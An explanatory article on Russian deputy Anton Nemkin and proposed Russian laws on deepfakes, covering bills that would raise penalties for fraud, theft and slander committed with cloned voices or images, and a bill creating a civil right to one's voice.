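# Anton Nemkin on deepfakes: criminal liability and the legal protection of voice and image

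## Anton Nemkin's role and the Russian legal background

Anton Igorevich Nemkin (born 22 August 1983) is a Russian politician from the governing party, United Russia. He entered the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 2021 and has commented on bills about deepfakes. Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Some proposals under discussion would increase the punishment for crimes committed using deepfakes, while others would give people a legal right over their own voice and likeness. Deepfakes of public officials are a related concern.

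Nemkin worked in the security services and then the technology business before entering politics. He studied at the academy of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency. *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports*, an investigation by the independent Russian outlet The Insider, gives his subject as "Computers, complexes, systems, and networks". He served in the FSB until 2014 and was a registered individual entrepreneur from 2017 to 2021. In 2018 he founded Sochi Digital Valley, a fund with an estimated 250 million rubles of private investment. He took a party-list seat in the Duma in autumn 2021, representing Perm Krai, a region in the Urals. The United States sanctioned him and other Duma members in March 2022 in response to the invasion of Ukraine, and Britain and Canada have also sanctioned him. He has been a vice-president of the Russian Automobile Federation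 since May 2025.

Nemkin's link to deepfake legislation is through the Duma's committee on information policy and information technology, where The Insider lists him as a member. The same article reports that he and his closest relatives own IT companies that created, among other things, a Russian messaging app called Serafim. It also connects him to a cryptocurrency exchange, Vladex, without explaining how. The article, an exposé of the whole committee, is decent evidence of his membership and gives some reason to consider his family's financial interest in the sector when reading his comments on digital regulation, but it doesn't link any of these businesses to deepfakes.

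Readers of the Russian press can easily confuse Nemkin with two colleagues. Anton Gorelkin was the first deputy chairman of the same committee, and Anton Tkachev belongs to a different party, New People.

It is unclear whether Nemkin still has a seat. The Duma he joined in 2021, the eighth since the Soviet period, ended its term on 30 September 2026, after elections held from 18 to 20 September. United Russia won 349 of the 450 seats in the ninth Duma, 140 from its party list and 209 in single-member districts. Life.ru's *Депутаты Госдумы IX созыва 2026* (2026), which follows the election commission's official decision, does not include Nemkin among the 140 party-list winners. He may still have gained a seat later, because Russian parties commonly put ministers and governors on their lists to attract votes, and many of them then decline their seats. Four of United Russia's winners had done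 so by the time Life.ru updated its page, including the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and the mayor of Moscow, Sergei Sobyanin. Each vacancy goes to another candidate from the same list, sometimes weeks later. *ЦИК передал вакантный мандат депутата Госдумы Антону Ткачеву* (2026), an article in the parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports that Tkachev got his seat this way on 3 November.

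Nemkin could have returned through a vacancy or a district, but neither is confirmed, so he is most safely described as a deputy of the eighth Duma. The new chamber has a Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence, led by Aleksandr Sidyakin of United Russia. Tkachev joined it on 17 November, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026). Nemkin's membership of the committee is also unconfirmed.

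### What a deepfake is and how it deceives

To clone a voice, someone collects recordings of the target, perhaps from voice messages or public videos, and a model converts them into a numerical description of the voice, including its pitch, timbre, rhythm and accent. A speech generator can then read any text aloud in that voice. In face-swapping, a model learns the target's face from photographs or video and draws it over an actor's face, matching expression and head movement frame by frame. Some systems do this fast enough for a live video call. The deception works because people treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity and stop checking. The caller may pose as a relative or an employer, describe an emergency and ask for money at once, and a poor connection helps to hide any flaws. If the request comes from the real person's hijacked messaging account, the contact details also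 look right.

Russian law was slow to define deepfakes. In *Deepfakes*, a comparison of five legal systems, Demkin (2024), a researcher at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, found a definition in a Supreme Court ruling of 25 June 2024 on election offences. The court described deepfakes as misleading images, audio and audiovisual material, "including" material made with computer technologies. This definition is wider than the usual technical sense because it does not require AI, so a crudely spliced recording could qualify. But the ruling covers only campaigning, where using a deepfake breaches the rules on campaign materials in the Code of Administrative Offences, a separate statute for minor violations. The Criminal Code forbids courts to apply criminal law by analogy, so a judge in a fraud trial could not simply borrow the election definition to impose a heavier penalty.

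As of 2024 Russia also had no specific rules for companies that provide deepfake tools. According to Demkin, the limits came from terms of service. Users of Kandinsky, the image generator of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, agree not to enter other people's personal data, which in effect leaves them to obtain consent themselves. China's 2022 regulation goes much further, obliging providers to verify users by phone number or official identifier, check that they have the rights to the material they upload, and label the output. The United States and Britain had mostly extended existing offences to cover deepfakes. The Russian proposals that Demkin lists combine several of these approaches: labelling, treating voices and images as biometric data (body or voice measurements that identify a person), a new personal right to one's voice, and tougher liability for particular offences, which is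 the only proposal that requires changing the Criminal Code.

### How a Criminal Code bill becomes law

Russia keeps its criminal offences in a single code, so adding a criminal penalty for deepfakes requires amending it. Any Duma deputy can propose an amendment, as can the president, the government, the Federation Council (the upper house) and its members, and the regional parliaments. The Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court can introduce bills only on matters within their competence.

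A bill to amend the Criminal Code must meet an extra requirement before it reaches the Duma. Under the 1996 law that brought the Code into force, a sponsor can introduce such a bill only with official opinions from the government and the Supreme Court. These opinions tend to address whether existing articles already cover the conduct, whether a court could apply the wording, and whether the sponsor has shown that current penalties are too light. The opinions need not be favourable, so a sponsor can go ahead even if both are negative. However, a bill that the government opposes has poor prospects in a chamber where the governing party holds more than three quarters of the seats.

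After a bill is introduced, the Duma's leadership assigns it to a responsible committee and may ask other committees for their views. In the ninth Duma, a Criminal Code bill would naturally go to the committee on criminal and administrative legislation. The State Duma (Государственная Дума) notice of 13 October 2026, *Избраны первые заместители и заместители председателей комитетов и комиссий Государственной Думы*, lists Irina Pankina of United Russia as that committee's first deputy chair. The committee that deals with digital policy would normally have an advisory role at most. A member of it who comments on a criminal bill he is not sponsoring therefore speaks as one of 450 deputies, though with some claim to technical knowledge.

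The Duma then considers the bill in three readings. Deputies vote on its general idea in the first. They consider amendments in the second, when the text can change a great deal, and vote on the final version as a whole in the third. The bill needs 226 votes to pass. The Federation Council then has 14 days to consider it, and an ordinary law counts as approved if the council does not take it up in that time. The president then has 14 days to sign the law or send it back.

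The 2024 deepfake crime bill, No. 718538-8, would increase the penalties for several crimes when the offender uses a victim's voice, image or biometric data. The final digit refers to the eighth Duma, but the election of a new Duma does not by itself remove a bill from the agenda.

### Fraud, theft and slander

Fraud and theft are both forms of *khishchenie*, the Criminal Code's term for the unlawful taking of another person's property. Under a note to Article 158, the offender must act for gain, take the property or turn it to his own or someone else's use, give nothing in return, and cause the owner a loss.

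Article 158 defines theft as the secret taking of another's property. Article 159 defines fraud as taking property, or acquiring a right to it, by deceit or abuse of trust. In a typical fraud, the victim hands over the money himself because he believes something false. Under the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on fraud cases, the falsehood can concern any circumstance, including who the offender is. A caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's son and collects a transfer is therefore committing fraud under existing law.

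Under the same ruling, the crime is theft rather than fraud if deceit only helps the offender get access to property, which he then takes without the owner's knowledge. The court's example is someone who logs in to a payment system with another person's details. By that reasoning, the charge in a voice-cloning case can depend on whom or what the voice deceived. A criminal who plays a cloned voice to a bank's automatic identity check and empties the account would probably be charged with theft. If he also tampered with the bank's software, a separate article on computer fraud could apply.

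Slander, under Article 128.1, is spreading knowingly false information that damages another person's honour and dignity or undermines their reputation. The person who makes a fake video of a neighbour taking a bribe knows it is false, but someone who forwards it believing it is real does not commit slander. The article also does not cover every deepfake made without the person's consent, since a harmless or flattering one damages nobody's reputation. Protection against such deepfakes has to come from civil law, which already covers a person's image.

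| Offence | Maximum penalties for the basic offence | Example of a heavier form |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, Article 158 | Fine of 80,000 rubles, or two years' imprisonment | Theft from a bank account: six years |
| Fraud, Article 159 | Fine of 120,000 rubles, or two years' imprisonment | Fraud by a group acting on a prior agreement: five years |
| Slander, Article 128.1 | Fine of 500,000 rubles, or 160 hours of compulsory work | Public slander on the internet: two years |

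Courts can also impose penalties in between, such as corrective labour or restrictions on movement, and can set a fine as the offender's income over a given period instead of a fixed sum. The heavier forms of the offences in the table already cover many deepfake cases. A call-centre scheme usually involves a group, and a defamatory video usually goes online, where slander can already lead to prison. Anyone proposing a new penalty has to show what it would add in such cases.

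### Qualifying features and aggravating circumstances

Each heavier form in the table depends on a qualifying feature (*kvalifitsiruyushchiy priznak*), a fact written into a specific article of the Code that moves the offence into a heavier penalty range. An aggravating circumstance (*otyagchayushcheye obstoyatelstvo*) is a fact listed in Article 63 that a court weighs against the offender within the existing range, whatever the crime. Press reports often use "aggravating" for both, although only a qualifying feature changes the penalty range.

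A man who tricks a pensioner out of a modest sum faces a maximum sentence of two years under Article 159. If he works with an accomplice under a prior agreement, the article treats that as a qualifying feature and the maximum rises to five years. If he works alone but wears a police uniform, the uniform is an aggravating circumstance under Article 63. The judge can then sentence him more severely, but the maximum remains two years.

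Raising the maximum sentence can also extend the time limit for prosecution, because that limit depends on the crime's grade, which the Code bases on the longest prison term the crime can carry. The limit is two years if the maximum is three years or less, and six years if the offence is intentional and the maximum is more than three years but no more than five. The extra four years could be more useful than the longer sentence to investigators trying to trace an anonymous caller, perhaps one abroad.

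For most minor crimes, a court can send a first-time offender to prison only if there is at least one aggravating circumstance, so in a case of basic fraud the use of a police uniform might decide whether the offender goes to prison. The list of aggravating circumstances in Article 63 is closed, so a judge cannot treat the use of a deepfake as one unless parliament has added it. The Code also bars a court from counting a fact as aggravating under Article 63 if it is already a qualifying feature of the offence.

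A sponsor who wants to punish deepfakes more harshly can therefore propose either of two kinds of amendment. A new entry in Article 63 would apply to every crime in the Code without changing the maximum penalties. Alternatively, the sponsor could add new qualifying features to each article separately, which would raise the maximum penalty only for those crimes. The 2024 deepfake crime bill amends individual articles, regardless of how headlines describe it. Like any law that increases punishment, it could apply only to acts committed after it came into force.

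## Deepfakes as grounds for heavier punishment in fraud, slander and theft

Two main bills have proposed heavier punishment for crimes in which the offender uses a deepfake. Yaroslav Nilov, a deputy from the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR), and Senator Alexei Pushkov introduced the 2024 bill. A group of LDPR deputies and two senators introduced the other, which would amend Article 63, in July 2026. Nemkin sponsored neither bill, and it is unclear whether he backed or commented on either.

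His comments on AI dated 2026 are more general. In June he called for protecting children from the harmful influence of neural networks and explaining the technology to them, according to RIA Novosti's *В Госдуме призвали оберегать детей от влияния нейросетей* (2026). In September he told the state broadcaster RT that control over autonomous systems and AI agents would become a key safety issue, especially if they could act on the internet by themselves. He added that the right response was not to stop the technology or artificially slow it, according to Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме призвали не допустить потери контроля человека над ИИ* (2026). Someone with that view could support or oppose heavier penalties for criminal use, so his position on the bills is unclear from these remarks.

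### From the 2023 draft to the 2024 bill

The LDPR announced its first draft on its Telegram channel in April 2023. Nilov, then deputy head of the party's Duma faction, argued that criminals could use altered images and videos to trick people out of money. The draft set maximum terms of five years for fraud and two years for theft. Two years was already the maximum for basic theft, so the theft provision would have added no prison time. A fraudster working alone would have faced up to five years instead of two, the same maximum as for a group.

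By June 2024 the newspaper Izvestia had seen a fuller text. www1.ru's *Criminal liability may be introduced in Russia for deepfakes* reports that the text covered slander, theft, fraud, extortion and causing property damage by deceit, with fines of up to 1.5 million rubles and prison terms of up to seven years. Nilov said the president's televised question-and-answer session at the end of 2023 had shown that the technology was in active use. He also said forged voices had left many people with nothing.

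The bill that Nilov and Pushkov submitted in September 2024 added computer fraud, making six articles in all. The criminologist Inna Alikhadzhiyeva (2025) gives the most detailed analysis of its text in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности*. The new qualifying feature is the use of the "image or voice (including falsified or artificially created)" of the victim or another person, or of their biometric data. According to www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back*, slander and fraud would each get a new paragraph with its own penalties. The table compares these penalties with those in the Code when the sponsors submitted the bill.

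| Offence | Basic maximum in 2024 | Existing heavier forms | Maximum under the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slander | Fine of 500,000 rubles, no prison | Online: fine of 1 million rubles, or two years | Fine of 1.5 million rubles, or two years |
| Fraud | Fine of 120,000 rubles, or two years | By a group: 300,000 rubles, or five years. More than 250,000 rubles taken: 500,000 rubles, or six years | Fine of 400,000 rubles, or six years |

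The sponsors would add the feature to the existing text of the other four articles, apparently to lists of qualifying features that already carry penalties. The seven-year maximum reported in June probably comes from extortion, where the first heavier form already carries that term.

The bill would change little for slander. For online posts, the usual case, it would only raise the maximum fine by half. Prison would be a new penalty only for slander outside the internet and other public settings, such as showing a fake video to a few colleagues.

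The change to fraud would matter most for someone who works alone and takes no more than 250,000 rubles. The maximum sentence in such a case is two years, or five if the loss is significant for the victim, and the bill would raise it to six. The Code treats an intentional crime as grave if the maximum is more than five years, so the change would extend the time limit for prosecution to ten years and make preparing the fraud a crime. Police who found a cloned voice and a list of targets on a suspect's computer could then bring a case before he had phoned anyone, even if he planned to take only small sums.

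### The case for heavier penalties

The sponsors' explanatory note, which Alikhadzhiyeva quotes, starts from the claim that a non-specialist can hardly tell modern fakes from reality. A 2025 test by the Russian technology company MWS AI gives this some support. The company showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated by a neural network. More than 60% could not tell the fakes from the real pictures, and 81% accepted one of the fakes as genuine, according to *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026) in the banking magazine Банковское обозрение. But MWS AI has a commercial interest in the subject, and judging photographs in a test is different from recognising a relative's voice on the phone. The test also did not measure how much more often a scam succeeds when it uses a generated picture.

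Real frauds are better evidence that deepfakes can deceive people who have reason to be careful. The legal scholar Ilya Mosechkin (2025) describes two in *Дипфейк-технологии и биометрические данные*. In the United Arab Emirates, criminals synthesised the voice of the head of a client company and persuaded a bank employee to transfer $35 million. In Hong Kong, an employee in a company's finance department joined a video conference with fake versions of the director and senior managers, and sent $25.6 million to five accounts. Mosechkin nevertheless doubts that the law should single out the technology. Realistic silicone masks and hand-retouched photographs can also pass for the real person, and in his view the danger comes from using someone else's identity, however the offender copies it.

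A deepfake does not necessarily make the crime more harmful. Russian law already measures much of the harm in fraud by the sum taken, and anyone who takes more than a million rubles faces up to ten years in prison. In a case like the one in Hong Kong, a Russian court could impose a sentence in that range whether the criminals had used a deepfake or a forged letter. If a deepfake lets a fraudster steal more, the existing penalties reflect at least part of the difference.

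Mosechkin points out that many offences take no account of the distress of the person whose face or voice the criminal copied. If a criminal clones a son's voice to steal from his mother, the son has also been wronged, even though he may lose no money. Mosechkin adds that copying another person's identity helps the offender avoid detection and shows that he planned the crime. Two other scholars whom Alikhadzhiyeva cites, Bodrov and Lebedeva, consider such crimes more dangerous partly because exposing a fake takes special software or an expert.

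Leonid Golovko, a specialist in criminal procedure, rejects this approach. In a 2023 interview that Alikhadzhiyeva quotes, he argued that fraud remains fraud whether the deceit is spoken, made by phone or supported by a fake video, and that existing law is sufficient. According to the interview's headline, deepfake fraud is easier to prove than ordinary deceit, the opposite of Bodrov and Lebedeva's view. Both could be right about different cases, since a saved video gives investigators something to examine, while an unrecorded call with a cloned voice leaves only the victim's memory. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that other lawyers took a similar view to Golovko's in February 2024, when the government was considering its own rules. They argued that new legislation might be excessive because the crimes committed with deepfakes were already punishable.

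That argument works well for group fraud and online slander, where the bill would add little, but less well for the lone fraudster. The Code already punishes fraud with an accomplice more heavily, and a convincing copy of a relative's voice may help a fraudster at least as much as an accomplice would. Golovko would presumably reply that the method of deceit should not matter, but the Code already gives weight to some methods in other crimes. For example, a separate provision punishes theft from a bank account more heavily, which parliament introduced partly because of the technical knowledge involved. Mosechkin says that provision is much criticised. Theft from accounts later became the typical form of theft, but the heavier penalty stayed. The same could happen with deepfakes if most telephone fraudsters start using cloned voices.

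The bill also does not increase the punishment for some of the worst uses of deepfakes. Alikhadzhiyeva lists dozens of offences outside the bill that a deepfake could facilitate, including market manipulation, forging documents, falsifying evidence and distributing pornography. She cites an estimate by the company Home Security Heroes that 98% of deepfakes are pornographic. A qualifying feature also cannot help when there is no underlying crime. Mosechkin describes voice actors who found in 2023 that others had cloned their voices and used them without permission, in one case to advertise erotic and pornographic material. Unless the result is defamatory, the actor may have only a civil claim.

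There is little evidence that heavier penalties would deter offenders. Mosechkin sees considerable potential in American and Chinese deepfake laws but says their effect is hard to judge because courts have rarely applied them. Парламентская газета's *Сенатор Шейкин объяснил рост мошенничества с использованием дипфейков* (2026) reports that Senator Artem Sheikin attributed the growth of deepfake fraud in Russia to tools that have become much more accessible and easier to use. Longer sentences do not make those tools harder to obtain or use, and they are unlikely to worry a caller who expects never to be identified. The longer time limit for prosecution might do more to deter offenders.

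Preventive measures do not rely on deterring the offender. In March 2025 the Duma gave a first reading to a package of about 30 measures against telephone and internet fraud, including compulsory labelling of calls from organisations and from international numbers. The Digital Development Ministry was already drafting a further package that would cover deepfakes, according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry drafting new measures to fight fraud, incl. droppers, deepfakes* (2025). Labelling could warn someone that a call supposedly from her son across town was coming from abroad, though it would not reveal that the voice was cloned.

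Mosechkin cites Matthew Feeney's argument that a general ban on deepfakes would obstruct speech and the press, and that the law should target only deliberate harm. The 2024 bill largely avoids this problem because it applies only to someone who commits one of the six crimes, so a satirist who makes an obvious parody of a minister would be no more liable than before.

### Three test cases

Suppose a man clones the voice of a woman's grandson, phones her and asks for 100,000 rubles to settle a car accident. If she sends the money, he has committed fraud. The new feature clearly applies, since he used the artificially created voice of "another person", which includes a grandson. Alikhadzhiyeva objects that the sponsors mention the victim's relatives in the extortion article but not in the fraud article, although it is typically fraudsters who imitate relatives. The wording is inconsistent, and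 the article on property damage has a third version, which refers to a person known to the victim, but this would not help the offender here.

A fraudster might avoid the heavier penalty by generating the face and voice of a bank employee who does not exist. His defence lawyer could argue that they belonged to no "person", even though the victim would be just as thoroughly deceived as by an imitation of a real employee.

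A thief who holds a forged image of someone's face up to a payment terminal that accepts faces, and so charges the victim's account, is probably committing theft. The bill covers this both as the use of a falsified image and as the use of biometric data. The sponsors included both terms because the law treats a face or voice as biometric data only in some situations. Theft from a bank account already carries a sentence of up to six years, so the bill would probably not raise the maximum. A silicone mask might also count as a falsified image, since the bill does not mention AI. Mosechkin's objection to laws that single out one technology is therefore weaker against this bill than against proposals that name AI.

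In the third case, a woman writes on social media that her neighbour steals from the shop where he works. She knows this is untrue, and she illustrates the post with a genuine photograph of him. The bill refers to an image or voice, "including" a falsified one, so genuine images count too. On a literal reading, the photograph would make her post a heavier form of slander and raise the maximum fine from 1 million to 1.5 million rubles.

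A court might avoid this result. The bill's title refers to "identity substitution" technologies, and its explanatory note is about convincing fakes. A judge could decide that a photograph that only identifies the post's subject is not a means of committing slander. But the title of an amending law does not become part of the Code, and the wording that would be added to the Code supports the prosecutor. The sponsors could fix this by deleting "including" and covering only falsified or artificially created images and voices. They would also need to keep a separate reference to genuine biometric data if they wanted to cover a thief who plays a real recording to a bank's voice check.

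Alikhadzhiyeva finds other faults in the drafting. The bill doesn't define "falsified" and "artificially created" or make clear whether they mean different things. It refers to an image "or" voice, although a video deepfake often copies both from the same person. It could also overlap with Article 272.1, which parliament added in late 2024 to punish the illegal use and transfer of computer data containing personal information. Someone who uses a stolen voice recording in a fraud might fall under both provisions, and the bill gives courts no criterion for choosing between them.

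### The official response and the bill's status

The government asked the sponsors to rework the bill. According to www1.ru's summary of its opinion, the government noted that legislation did not yet regulate identity-substitution technologies. The opinion is probably the one of 22 July 2024 that the government later cited in its response to a similar proposal. It is unclear what the Supreme Court said in its own opinion.

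The government's objection is only partly convincing. A court can decide whether a fraudster imitated someone's son without a statute on voice cloning, because "image" and "voice" are ordinary words. But the lack of regulation makes it harder to say what counts as "falsified". A photograph with a brightened background and a recording with the noise removed are both altered in some sense.

The bill had apparently not become law by late 2026, and it is unclear whether it has had a first reading. The LDPR proposed a different amendment in July 2026, which suggests that the earlier one had stalled. In September the lawyer Boris Gerasin said that Russian law still contained no direct ban on deepfakes and that the Civil Code limited their use, according to RT's *Юрист Герасин рассказал, по каким признакам можно распознать дипфейк* (2026). His statement is consistent with the bill not having passed,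 although the bill would not have banned deepfakes as such.

### The proposal to amend Article 63

Other deputies proposed in 2025 to add the use of AI to the list of aggravating circumstances in Article 63, which would leave the maximum penalties unchanged. The government declined to support the idea. In a draft response from May 2025, described in www1.ru's *ИИ — ещё не отягчающее*, it called the measure premature, arguing that regulating AI required a systematic approach and that isolated amendments could create legal uncertainty. A text this broad does risk uncertainty. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter has used AI to commit a crime, but it is hard to see why that should count against him when using a dictionary would not.

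The LDPR's bill of 14 July 2026, No. 1288702-8, is narrower. LDPR deputies led by party leader Leonid Slutsky sponsored it with senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin. It covers video, audio and images made with AI "or other technical means" of processing information, if they imitate words or actions that a real person never said or did. It also covers invented people, whom the 2024 wording left out. It would not cover the spelling-correction example or a genuine photograph in a slanderous post, and it probably would not cover a silicone mask.

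Despite these improvements, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko replied that the government's position was the same and that the comments in its opinions of 22 July 2024 and 22 August 2025 still applied, as Парламентская газета's *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026) reports. The call for a systematic approach may become harder to maintain if parliament adopts a general law on AI. ПРАЙМ's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026) reported in June that a bill with definitions and basic principles could be considered by the end of the year.

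Legal scholars disagree about Article 63. Alikhadzhiyeva prefers it to the 2024 bill because a single entry would cover every crime, and parliament would not have to keep adding articles as criminals found new uses for deepfakes. However, her own draft would apply to any crime committed with personal data, genuine or fake. Names and phone numbers are personal data, so the entry would cover a large share of ordinary frauds and would not distinguish deepfake crimes from others.

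Mosechkin thinks that heavier forms of an offence, with their own penalties, separate more dangerous crimes from less dangerous ones better than an aggravating circumstance does. He proposes a new offence instead, Article 136.1, for forging biometric data, or making or dealing in forged data, in order to commit or conceal another crime. He models it on the existing rule on forged documents, since a copied face can now open a door or authorise a payment just as a false passport can. The offence would apply to the cloned grandson and the forged face at the terminal, whatever tools the offender used, but not to the neighbour's genuine photograph. It would also cover someone who makes the fake and sells it to a fraudster. Senator Vladimir Kozhin's 2026 draft would go further, with fines for some deepfakes that are not crimes, according to www1.ru's *Penalties for deepfakes are being prepared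 in Russia* (2026).

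## A legal right to one's voice and image

If a cloned voice neither deceives nor defames anyone, the actor it imitates has to rely on civil law. Russia's Civil Code gives people explicit control over their image but does not mention their voice. A 2024 bill would protect the voice in nearly the same way as the image.

It is unclear whether Nemkin supports that bill, which remedies he prefers, or whose consent he would require for a synthetic voice. Besides his remarks on children and autonomous systems, he said in June 2026 that lawmakers had to work out the state's attitude to neural networks, according to RIA Novosti. That statement is compatible with almost any rule on voices.

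### What the law already protects

Article 152.1 of the Civil Code requires a person's consent to publish or use their image, including photographs, video and works of art. In *Уголовно-правовые и цивилистические аспекты охраны голоса*, Elena Khokhlova (2025), of Russia's Second Cassation Court, argues that the law does not properly protect AI-generated images and that the article should expressly require consent for them. But the article already covers paintings, which are also new pictures rather than copies of a photograph, so a court could probably apply it to an AI-generated likeness without an amendment.

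Consent is unnecessary in three situations:

- The use serves a state, social or other public interest.
- The image comes from a public place or event, and the person is not its main subject.
- The person posed for payment.

Under the public interest exception, as the Supreme Court explained in its 2015 guidance, a newspaper can publish a politician's picture as part of a political debate, but not merely to satisfy curiosity about his private life or to make money. The guidance also says that people who post their own photographs online do not by doing so allow others to use them. After a person's death, the right to consent passes to the children and surviving spouse, or to the parents if there are none. A court can order unlawful copies destroyed, and the person pictured can demand that an image be taken off the internet.

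Someone whose face appears in a deepfake video therefore has a usable claim, even if the video is flattering. For an audio recording, the person would need a different legal basis, and the obvious one to try first is the rules on biometric data. These rules require written consent in most cases, but under the 2006 law on personal data, a voice counts as biometric only if the person can be identified from it and the organisation holding the recording uses it for that purpose. A bank that checks customers' voices over the phone meets both conditions, but a studio that uses a cloned voice to narrate an audiobook does not, because it isn't trying to identify anyone.

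The case of Alyona Andronova, a dubbing actress, shows how little protection this leaves. As Khokhlova recounts, Andronova recorded texts in various intonations for Tinkoff Bank, now T-Bank. Her contract did not mention voice synthesis, and she said staff had assured her that the bank would use the synthetic voice only in its call centre and to train its digital assistant, Oleg. In 2023 friends recognised her voice in pornographic material. They sent her a link to a page where anyone could type a text, choose an emotion and hear the result in her voice. Andronova sued for compensation, the removal of the synthetic voice and an end to the use of her recordings, saying that she had lost work and control over her voice.

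Moscow's Savyolovsky District Court rejected the claim in August 2024. The contract had given the bank exclusive rights to the recordings, with no time limit, and allowed it to pass them on. The court accepted that the bank had done so and had not synthesised the voice itself. Andronova appealed. Khokhlova believes the biometric rules would not have helped Andronova either, because she had agreed to make the recordings and the bank did not use them to identify her.

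Performers' rights have a similar gap. They protect a particular performance and its recording, and Andronova had signed her rights away. A voice clone also produces sentences the actor never spoke, so the new audio may not infringe any performance, even if making the clone required copying old recordings.

### The voice bill

Russian voice-over artists asked the Duma for protection in January 2023, fearing that synthetic speech would become cheaper than hiring them. Andronova later started a petition to add the voice to Article 152.1. Senators Andrei Klishas, Artem Sheikin, Natalia Kuvshinova and Ruslan Smashnev and Duma deputy Daniil Bessarabov instead proposed a separate article in Bill No. 718834-8, which they introduced in September 2024. According to www1.ru's *Protecting a person's voice from AI proposed in Russia* (2024), Sheikin said that the law did not establish a right to one's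 voice, which made it difficult to use a voice in civil dealings.

The proposed Article 152.3 would require a person's consent before anyone published or used their voice, whether in a genuine recording or a recreated one. It closely follows the article on images, including its rules on use after death and its exceptions for public interest, public places and payment. A court could order unlawful recordings to be withdrawn and destroyed, and the person could have them removed from the internet.

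The payment exception is a serious flaw. As Khokhlova points out, the draft allows any use of a voice if the person was paid for the recording. Dubbing actors are normally paid, so the exception would remove protection from the people who had asked for it. Andronova might well have lost her case under the new article too. Khokhlova suggests requiring the contract to state the purpose for which the voice will be used, which would solve most of the problem. Her fear that the exception would permit crimes committed with a paid recording seems exaggerated, since a civil-law exception does not excuse fraud.

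The government opposed the bill mainly because it considered the voice protected already. Article 150 of the Civil Code lists "intangible goods", such as dignity and privacy, and the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2021 that the list is open. In an opinion signed by Dmitry Grigorenko, the government said that these goods included the voice. It added that courts could already stop a violation and restore the earlier situation, and that the laws on personal data and sound recordings offered further protection. The president's council on civil legislation also called the bill redundant.

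The government is right that a judge could protect a voice under Article 150. Budnik and Evpak (2024), in *Human Voice*, also consider that article applicable, although they support specific legislation. But Article 150 does not specify when consent is necessary or what the exceptions are. It also lets other people defend a dead person's intangible goods only where the law provides for it, so an actor's children might have no claim over a posthumous clone. The new article would give them that claim. In Belarus, Bogustov (2026) similarly finds in *О возможных механизмах охраны права гражданина на голос* that data protection and performers' rights do not fully protect a voice from unauthorised use.

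The bill's status since these objections is unclear. In April 2026 the Duma passed a narrower rule requiring written consent for AI-made voices and images in election campaigns, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026). Senator Kozhin's draft from March 2026 would put a consent requirement in the law on information instead of the Civil Code, www1.ru reported. The voice bill contains no criminal penalties, although the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for criminal liability for audio deepfakes when it appeared, according to TASS's *Russia needs law protecting citizens from audio deepfakes as soon as possible*.

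### Personal right, property or biometric data

The voice bill treats a voice as a personal right. People can allow others to use their voice but cannot sell the right itself. Under the Supreme Court's guidance on images, people can withdraw consent to the use of their image, though they may have to compensate the other side for its losses. Courts would probably apply the same rule to voices.

Alternatively, the law could treat a voice as property that its owner can license, sell or leave to heirs. The American state of Tennessee did this in 2024 with a law that covers simulations as well as real recordings if listeners can readily attribute them to a particular person. Russian scholars have considered both approaches. In *Цифровая идентификация гражданина*, Novokshonova (2025) discusses a person's digital image both as an intangible good and as the subject of exclusive rights, like those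 an author has in a book.

Rules that treat a voice as biometric data, by contrast, control how organisations collect and use it to identify people. The table shows how the three approaches apply to an actor whose voice has been cloned, an impressionist who uses no technology, and a stranger who naturally sounds like someone famous.

| Case | Personal right | Property | Biometric data |
|---|---|---|---|
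| Dubbing actor cloned without consent | Can stop the use, but probably not under the 2024 bill if paid for the recording | Can stop the use or charge for it, unless she has sold the right | Little protection unless someone uses her voice to identify her |
| Impressionist | Probably free under the 2024 bill | May be liable for a deliberate commercial imitation | Free |
| Stranger who sounds alike | Free to use his own voice | Free, unless hired to pass for the other person | Free, and controls his own data |

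A property right in one's voice and image is attractive to a famous actor who can negotiate. James Earl Jones, the original voice of Darth Vader, let a film company recreate his voice from old recordings. Tom Hanks, however, had to warn fans about a dental advertisement that used an AI copy of him without permission. RBC (2026) describes years of disputes over authorised and unauthorised copies in *Как используют ИИ-копии знаменитостей в кино, рекламе и видеоиграх*.

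A less famous actor may have to accept whatever contract the studio offers. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, according to Khokhlova, actors objected to proposals to scan their faces and voices for a day's minimum pay and reuse the copies in any film. A property right would not prevent such a deal and might make it easier to enforce. A personal right is better for these actors because they can withdraw consent, although a producer may hesitate to build a long series around a voice they could lose. In Britain, more than 5,000 people in the creative professions have called for such a right, which they call a "right to personality", RBC reported in *Более 5 тыс. актеров призвали власти Великобритании ввести «право на личность»* (2026).

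The Russian bill deals with voices recreated by special technology, so it probably would not affect an impressionist who imitates a singer without it. In the United States, by contrast, a federal appeals court in 1988 allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a car advertisement that imitated her voice. She had refused to take part, and Ford's agency had hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. The court limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a widely known and distinctive voice to sell a product, so the ruling does not cover stage impressions.

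The scope of protection also depends on how broadly the law defines a voice. Budnik and Evpak want the law to protect "vocal identity", which would include a performer's pronunciation and delivery as well as pitch and timbre. They argue that rappers, for example, are recognisable mainly by how they articulate words. Artem Budnik's *Просодия как элемент правовой охраны голоса гражданина* (2025) similarly examines prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, as part of what the law should protect. A broad definition would make it harder to escape liability by slightly changing a clone's pitch, but it would also come close to giving performers ownership of a style, which others have always been free to borrow.

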